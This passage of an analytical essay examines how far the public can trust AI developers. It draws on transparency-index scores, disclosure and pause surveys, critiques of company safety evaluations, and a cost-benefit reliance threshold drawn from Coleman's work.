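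These experiments therefore can't show that a rise in trust was warranted. Researchers would need to compare a careful company with a careless one, using an open and a vague report for each. Suppose a detailed report raises the share of people who trust the careful company from 40% to 60%. If trust in the careless company also rises to 60%, people are responding to the detail rather than the companies' conduct. If the careless company's report reveals skipped tests and trust in it falls to 20%, openness has helped people tell the companies apart. Researchers should also include a careless company that lies in its report, since real companies might do so.

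### A survey about pausing

A pause in development would give the public a stronger reason to trust AI companies than a blog post would. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026. Seventy-two per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Fifty-one per cent said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, including 18% who said it would do so a lot. Among opponents of a pause, 31% said it would increase their trust.

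The participants were predicting their own reactions, which is hard, and the online sample was not random. The results also don't distinguish a pause that a company chooses, to its own disadvantage, from one that a government imposes on every developer. After an imposed pause, people might reasonably trust the next models more without thinking better of the companies.

Just Capital's findings on disclosure come from a separate review of documents, so they can't show whether disclosure raises trust. Just Capital checked 1,002 large American companies, most of which are not AI developers, for nine kinds of AI disclosure. It found none at 498 companies and all nine only at Salesforce. The criteria were deliberately broad. For example, a company could earn credit for human oversight by mentioning it in its AI policy. Salesforce had scored zero for testing its models in Wang and colleagues' earlier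 check of the White House commitments.

### How disclosure can inflate trust

People can mistake openness for honesty. Participants in Prissé and colleagues' study rewarded companies for explanations that the participants never saw, much as users of the nutrition app responded to empty explanations. A developer can also disclose small faults without mentioning large ones. If it admits that its chatbot is bad at arithmetic, readers may be more likely to believe a later claim about safety testing that they can't check.

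A long report can look rigorous even if the testing was poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to present test results. It warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, though the score measures only documentation, and calls this "safetywashing". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same word for disclosures that create an appearance of safety without meaningfully improving it.

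Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had grown longer since the first index, even though average scores fell in the latest one. Much of the extra length came from the researchers' own instructions, but some of it was reasons for disclosing nothing. Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 questions. Google was sometimes more specific, saying for example that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Specific reasons like this are more useful because experts can dispute them.

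Developers can also choose tests that suit them. Twelve of the 13 developers in the index published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help sell a model, while results on risk could increase a company's legal liability. As with the leaderboard scores, readers need to know how many tests the developer ran but didn't report.

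The type of test matters too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. These tests make models easy to compare, but models soon get nearly everything right. It is also unclear what a high score implies about the real danger, since answering questions about a virus is very different from helping a beginner grow one in a laboratory.

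Even honest, well-run tests may not support the developer's conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for concluding, usually without explaining why, that their models weren't too dangerous, even though the models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous knowledge. The post adds that the companies didn't draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

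Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of difficult questions about viruses, and specialists average 40%. The developer could still be right that the model wouldn't help a beginner much, because laboratory work takes practical skill. But the developer has to make that argument and say what result would have changed its mind. Otherwise, readers are trusting its judgement, however many figures it publishes.

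The companies have since changed their claims. A follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their most powerful models might substantially help extremists to make biological weapons. The companies argue that the models are safe because safeguards block dangerous answers and prevent theft of the models. This is more candid, but readers now need evidence about the safeguards. In the index, which mostly covered earlier models, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and no developer had made such tests repeatable.

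### What a transparency score measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have disclosed. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers. The table shows results from the third edition, published in December 2025. The middle columns give the share of available points for three subjects.

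| Developer | Total (of 100) | Risks | Monitoring after release | Sources of training data | Who drafted the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 40% | 86% | 58% | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% | 71% | 92% | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 57% | 25% | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 43% | 33% | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 40% | 57% | 17% | Company |
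| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 71% | 8% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 0% | 17% | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | 29% | 33% | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% | 0% | 17% | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 43% | 0% | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Researchers |

The paper gives two totals each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher totals because only those fit the published average of 40.69.

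A high score means that a developer has answered many questions outsiders might want to ask, whether or not the answers are reassuring. A developer can earn a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would withhold a model, even if that level is recklessly high. It gets the same credit for disclosing its water use in training as for naming the outsiders it hired to test for risks. It may also earn a point for saying that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

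OpenAI scored only three points more than DeepSeek, yet the Future of Life Institute later gave OpenAI a C for safety and DeepSeek an F. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because a company can keep its training data secret and still test its models for danger. For someone interested in safety testing, the columns on risks and monitoring are more useful than the total.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. Companies that drafted their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Anthropic gave feedback but didn't draft its own report, so its score may understate what it would have been willing to disclose. IBM's answers closely followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google but says these did not affect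 the scores.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The drop exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers had replaced more than half the questions, made others stricter and added new companies. Some of the decline was real. OpenAI, for example, named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of those contacted submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

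### What disclosure is good for

Even a flawed model report gives experts something to examine. The LessWrong post used the companies' own publications to find fault with their reasoning. Epoch AI also used public model cards, but judged that Anthropic had been largely justified in adopting stricter precautions against biological misuse. The public can benefit from such work without reading the reports.

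Disclosure also makes it easier to catch a company retreating. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the company warned, suspended and banned people who broke its rules. Its report on o3, a later model, had much less about enforcement. Wan and colleagues could point out the difference because they had the older document. A journalist would have good reason to ask OpenAI about the difference, though it doesn't prove that the company became less strict.

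Persistent requests can also produce new information. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed their measures, some because of requests made for the index. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

Published statements can also support enforcement. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking the Act's rules apply from August 2026. A false summary would give a regulator specific grounds to act. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* recommends that a developer's model card, usage policy and licence be consistent, which would make selective disclosure harder.

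Disclosure can also lower trust, and sometimes it should. A developer that admits its model could help extremists gives people a reason to worry, and perhaps to demand better safeguards. In Xu and Dong's experiment, among Americans who thought the company equally informative and accountable, those who had read the detailed post were slightly less willing to use its product. The frank account of its limitations may have put them off, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

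### Why the cost of admitting AI use is a separate matter

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people who admit to using AI in their work are trusted less. The finding is about users of AI, not developers. A client who learns that a consultant used a chatbot may feel that the consultant handed over work the client had paid a person to do. People already expect OpenAI to use AI. Its disclosures are about how it tests models and handles data, and the finding gives it no reason to keep those things secret.

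*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in journalism. Forty people read news articles that a chatbot had helped to write. Detailed notes about the use of AI lowered readers' trust and made them less likely to subscribe, but one-line notes did not. Both kinds of note made readers check the sources more often, and about two-thirds of readers preferred the detailed version. Again, readers were judging a news outlet that used AI, not the company that built the AI. The closest equivalent for a developer would be admitting that a chatbot had written its safety report.

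### A test for any disclosure

Before a disclosure raises their trust, readers should ask what the developer would have published if the facts had been bad.

| What the developer published | What it would probably have published if the facts had been bad | What readers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A post saying that safety is its priority | The same post | Almost nothing |
| One good result from an unknown number of tests | A different good result | Very little |
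| A good result that outsiders can reproduce | A worse result, or a false one that somebody could expose | The model did well on that test |
| A good result from an auditor with a contractual right to publish | A bad result, from the auditor if not from the developer | The developer probably did well on whatever the auditor examined |
| A prompt, detailed report of a serious failure | The facts were bad, and it published them | Something went wrong, but the developer's reporting deserves more trust |

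Readers usually have to guess whether a developer would have published a bad result, but its history can help. If it has published embarrassing results before, without a leak or a regulator forcing it to, readers have more reason to believe its good ones. If it has released ten models and reported no serious problem with any of them, either the models were all fine or the developer doesn't publish bad news, and readers can't tell which from its reports alone.

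## Deciding how far to rely on a developer

Whether to use a developer's chatbot depends on what the user could lose as well as on how trustworthy the developer is. If a student and a hospital both think a developer is 82% likely to be trustworthy, the student could reasonably use its chatbot for help with French verbs, while the hospital could reasonably refuse to upload patients' records because it has far more to lose.

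### The reliance threshold

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman compared trusting someone to placing a bet. A Norwegian shipowner once telephoned the London bank Hambros because a Dutch shipyard wouldn't release his ship without £200,000. A manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. On Coleman's account, the manager had to weigh what the bank would gain if the shipowner repaid it, what it would lose if he didn't, and how likely he was to repay. Coleman calls advancing the money "placing trust", but since it is an action, it is closer to reliance.

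For an AI developer, let *p* be the probability that it does what someone relies on it to do. *G* is what that person gains if it does, and *L* is what they lose if it doesn't, both compared with not relying on it. On average, relying on the developer pays if:

*p × G > (1 − p) × L*

Adding *p × L* to both sides and dividing by *L + G* gives the threshold:

*p > L ÷ (L + G)*

The table applies it to the 82% estimate, which came from an invented developer that had published a safety policy and passed a thorough audit.

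| Loss compared with gain | Threshold | Average result at 82%, if the gain is 1 | Rely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | +0.64 | Yes |
| 4 times the gain | 80% | +0.10 | Yes, barely |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | −0.80 | No |
| 99 times the gain | 99% | −17.00 | No |

The 82% estimate in the second row is too close to the 80% break-even point to rely on, because it is built from guesses. Without counting the safety policy, the estimate would be exactly 80%, and neither choice would be better than the other. An investigator starting from even odds would need about four independent audits as thorough as that one to pass the 99% threshold.

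The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If the student's old textbook provides 60% of the benefit at no risk, the chatbot has less to add, and an 80% threshold rises to 92%.

The calculation assumes that a trustworthy developer is certain to keep the commitment and an untrustworthy one is certain to break it. If trustworthy developers instead kept it 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 40%, an 82% chance that a developer is trustworthy would mean about an 85% chance that it keeps the commitment.

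Coleman observes that people look for information that will move their estimate well above or well below the threshold. An audit is therefore worth paying for when its result could change the decision, which is not the case for the student.

### Where the formula strains

The formula assumes that whoever decides also bears the loss. Coleman was describing people who voluntarily put their own resources in someone else's hands. Suppose a firm would gain 1 from using a chatbot and lose 4 if the developer leaked its customers' files, while the customers would lose another 95. The firm's threshold is 80%, but the threshold for everyone together is 99%. If the chance that the developer keeps the files safe is 82%, the firm would go ahead when it shouldn't. Even counting the customers' losses doesn't make the decision fair if they get none of the benefit and nobody asked them.

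Coleman's rule is less suited to harms that cannot be undone, because it is meant for someone who is neutral about risk. Averages are most useful to people who can survive a bad result and bet again, and even a small chance of disaster with each new model adds up over many releases. The rule also leaves out the value of waiting. A government that delays a launch can allow it next month, but it can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already copied.

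The probability may be little more than a guess, and Coleman notes that it is often the least known of the three quantities. But a range is sometimes enough. If an investigator can say only that *p* lies between 60% and 90%, she can still accept a bet with a 50% threshold and reject one with a 99% threshold. For a threshold of 80%, she needs better evidence or a way to reduce the stakes. A more precise estimate of *p* won't help much if nobody can say how large the loss could be, as with some of the dangers that developers warn about.

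### Choosing a product and granting power

A person choosing a chatbot decides mainly for themselves and can usually leave, whereas a citizen considering how much power a developer should have is helping to decide for people who can't. Refusing to use the product does almost nothing to protect the citizen from a dangerous model, so the useful question is which decisions the company should make alone and who should be able to overrule it. The citizen also has to think further ahead, because the company's managers will change and power is hard to take back. It is consistent to use a chatbot every day and also want a law that stops its developer from deciding alone when a model is safe to release.

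*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that raises people's premiums using a program that predicts illness. The paper argues that a customer could be justified in distrusting the program even though independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer profits from overestimating her risk. Her distrust could be justified even if the insurer doesn't overestimate it. To judge whether her premium is fair, she should give more weight to a check of past predictions against actual illnesses than to the insurer's incentive. The incentive should matter more to her if she is voting on whether insurers may use such programs at all, because it will remain after the people now resisting it are gone.

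### Whether to start from trust or distrust

Few people have time to investigate every developer, so most need a default level of trust. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) argues for distrust. The three advocacy groups want companies to prove at each stage that their systems are not harmful, and they want simple prohibitions that regulators can easily enforce. They think that rules built mainly on audits favour the largest companies. Their model is drug approval in the United States, where a company must test a drug on animals and then in three phases of human trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter the human trials reaches the market. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report, quotes the framework and agrees that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed.

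The retreat from promises to pause and the false pollution reports in Gujarat support putting the burden of proof on companies. So does Schneier's view, if right, that companies behave as badly as the law and their reputations allow. The comparison with drugs is weaker, as the groups partly concede. A drug has a defined use, but nobody could prove a general-purpose chatbot harmless in every use. The high failure rate in trials is also a good reason to doubt an untested drug, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often developers break their promises.

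The political scientist Pippa Norris argues for scepticism, which means checking first and then trusting or distrusting according to the result. She contrasts it with credulous trust and cynical mistrust. Her evidence is about governments. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) compared surveys of public trust with expert ratings of how well each country is governed. In 43 societies with relatively free information, better-governed countries had more trusting citizens (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match). In 35 closed societies, there was no significant relationship (−0.15), and people expressed more trust under more autocratic governments. Some were probably afraid to answer honestly, and others had heard little but propaganda.

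These figures suggest that people can judge an institution reasonably well if they can find out what it does. Norris compared countries, so the figures don't show that individuals who check judge better than those who don't. Developers also control most of the information about their own safety testing, so even people in a free country may judge that testing from a position similar to that of citizens in a closed one. *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), a review of the book in which Norris develops her argument, finds "trust but verify" robust "for those who can actually verify". It objects to calling people credulous when they have no independent information, and that objection would also apply to the public when a developer keeps its tests secret.

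Distrusting every developer also means missing out on benefits. Suppose a developer is 95% likely to perform, and relying on it brings a gain of 1 if it does and a loss of 4 if it doesn't. Someone who refuses to rely on it gives up 0.75 on average each time, and may never discover the mistake. In an experiment reported in *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money at stake. They greatly underestimated how many would prove trustworthy. People normally find out when their trust was a mistake but not when their distrust was, and participants who got feedback whether or not they had trusted the stranger became less cynical.

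That remedy is harder to apply to developers, because using a chatbot doesn't reveal whether its developer tests for dangerous abilities. The feedback would have to come from outsiders who examine developers whether or not the public trusts them. Suspicion doesn't seem to make people better judges either. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical*, cynics are worse than other people at spotting liars, though spotting a liar face to face is very different from assessing a company.

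Blanket suspicion also removes a developer's reward for behaving well, and so does blanket trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which users and developers deal with each other repeatedly. In one version, a developer earns 4 each time somebody uses its product. Safety costs it 0.5, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty of 0.1. The table gives average earnings per round over ten rounds.

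| What users do | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the product | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never use it | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every time, and leave after a failure | 3.5 | 0.39 |

Developers do better by being safe only in the last row. But checking takes effort. When Bashir and colleagues made checking easy in their simulations, developers became safe and people used the products. When they made it hard, users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and most users eventually gave up on the products. A penalty larger than the cost of safety would make safety the better choice for developers even if no user checked, but the model assumes that every unsafe developer is penalized, and real regulators would have to catch them first. The model also treats all users alike and leaves out differences in what people can find out, so it supports the logic of the argument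 but doesn't measure how real companies respond.

Distrust can also be a fair response to how an institution treats people. Alfano and Huijts (2020), in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, recommend "fine-tuning" trust and not maximizing it, and they describe five ways in which people reasonably come to distrust companies and governments:

- The institution consults the public after it has already decided.
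- It appears to choose experts who will support it.
- It dismisses people's fears and values as irrational.
- It provides information too late, or not the information people want.
- It allows only technical arguments, or rules out important alternatives from the start.

Alfano and Huijts draw their evidence from disputed energy projects, including a wind farm in Australia and a plan to store carbon dioxide underground in the Netherlands. In the Dutch case, critics claimed that somebody had kept a professor's unfavourable report out of the decision. These cases show how distrust arises, but not that the projects were dangerous, since a company can run a sham consultation about a safe carbon store. The five signs are therefore better evidence of whether a developer takes account of the people it affects than of whether its engineers are competent. Alfano and Huijts add that groups an institution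 has neglected or betrayed have particular reason to distrust it, so two people may reasonably start with different levels of trust in the same developer.

Much of the dispute over defaults disappears if people separate their estimate of a developer's trustworthiness from the threshold that estimate must meet before they rely on the developer. High stakes justify a higher threshold, but someone who also lowers the estimate because of them counts the stakes twice. A regulator can require near-certainty before the release of a dangerous model while thinking that its developer is probably honest. For everyday uses with small losses, Norris's approach is better than automatic distrust, provided that somebody can do the checking.

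### Between full trust and refusal

A person can rely on a developer to keep some commitments but not others. Paaßen and colleagues think it is appropriate to both trust and distrust a system that is good at some tasks but not others, and they cite research suggesting that people can do both at once. An accountant might use a chatbot to draft letters but still work out the tax by hand.

Limiting exposure is often easier than improving the estimate. Suppose a clinic would lose 99 times what it gains if a developer leaked its letters, but only four times as much if staff first removed names and other identifying details. The threshold drops from 99% to 80%, so the same 82% estimate becomes enough. Keeping a second supplier and spare copies of important files also reduces the loss. Alfano and Huijts suggest small "test" dependencies, in which people risk a little to learn how the other party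 behaves. These work best for people who can absorb a small loss, and for failures that show up quickly. A clinic could ask harmless questions for a month without learning whether the developer deletes conversations.

A guarantee moves part of the loss to somebody else. If an insurer would pay three-quarters of a loss that is four times the gain, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only credibility if they recommend the wrong party, from guarantors, who lose money. Hambros was a guarantor because it owed the Dutch side the £200,000 whether or not the shipowner repaid it. An insurer willing to cover a developer's leaks therefore gives stronger evidence that the developer is secure than a consultant who praises its security. However, money does little to repair the harm from a leaked diagnosis, and it cannot undo a death.

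For harms that users can't limit or insure against, supporting regulation is usually the best option. People can support it without believing that regulators are always competent. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents another mathematical model, in which users trust AI only if regulators are effective. This gives regulators a reason to do their job and developers a reason to be careful, as long as regulation isn't too expensive. A citizen can apply the same condition by asking how many inspections a regulator made last year and what it did when developers failed them.

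### Deciding in advance what would change the judgement

Someone who has already chosen a developer will be tempted to explain away bad news about it. They can guard against this by writing down the estimate, the threshold, the events that would change either, and a date for the next review. The table shows what a firm might write if it relied on the invented developer with an estimate of 82% and a threshold of 80%.

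| Event | Planned response |
|---|---|
| The developer refuses a second audit, which 10% of trustworthy developers and 50% of untrustworthy ones would do | Lower the estimate to 48% and stop relying on it |
| It delays a profitable launch after a bad test result, which 90% of trustworthy developers and 30% of untrustworthy ones would do | Raise the estimate to 93% and consider using it for more |
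| It rewrites its promise to commit to less | Treat the old promise as withdrawn and start a new estimate |
| It promptly reports a leak that nobody else had noticed | Stop uploading files until it fixes the fault, but give it credit for honesty |
| A year passes without news | Find out whether anyone was checking before changing the estimate |

The percentages are again guesses, and the firm should use the same list for the developer's competitors.

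Anyone relying on a developer also has to decide how often to check its behaviour. In Bashir and colleagues' model, one type of user checks every time until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. If a check finds a failure, the user goes back to checking every time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this takes fewer than half as many checks, on average, as checking every time. But if the developer became careless once checks were reduced, an average of three failures would go unnoticed before a check caught one. That might be acceptable for mistakes in routine letters, but not for dangerous models. Another type of user stops using the product after three failures in a row but, unlike most people who distrust a company, still checks occasionally and returns if the developer has improved.

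An estimate that never changes may still be right, since little may have happened. To check, a person can list the main events of the past two years and ask which ones changed the estimate. If there are events on the list but none changed the estimate, they have probably stopped paying attention or found excuses.

People should also ask what caused any changes in their trust. Coleman recalls that in the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, students' reputations would climb mysteriously and then collapse. Professors had little contact with students and formed their opinions largely from one another, so each professor's praise seemed to confirm the others'. When one of them saw a student's disappointing work, they all lost confidence in that student. If a person's trust in a developer rises and falls only with the opinions of friends or a favourite commentator, it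 may depend more on those people than on anything the company has done.

People who distrust every developer can try a similar exercise. They can name an action that would change their minds, one that a careful company could take but a careless one probably wouldn't. If they can't think of one, companies have no reason to try to earn their trust.
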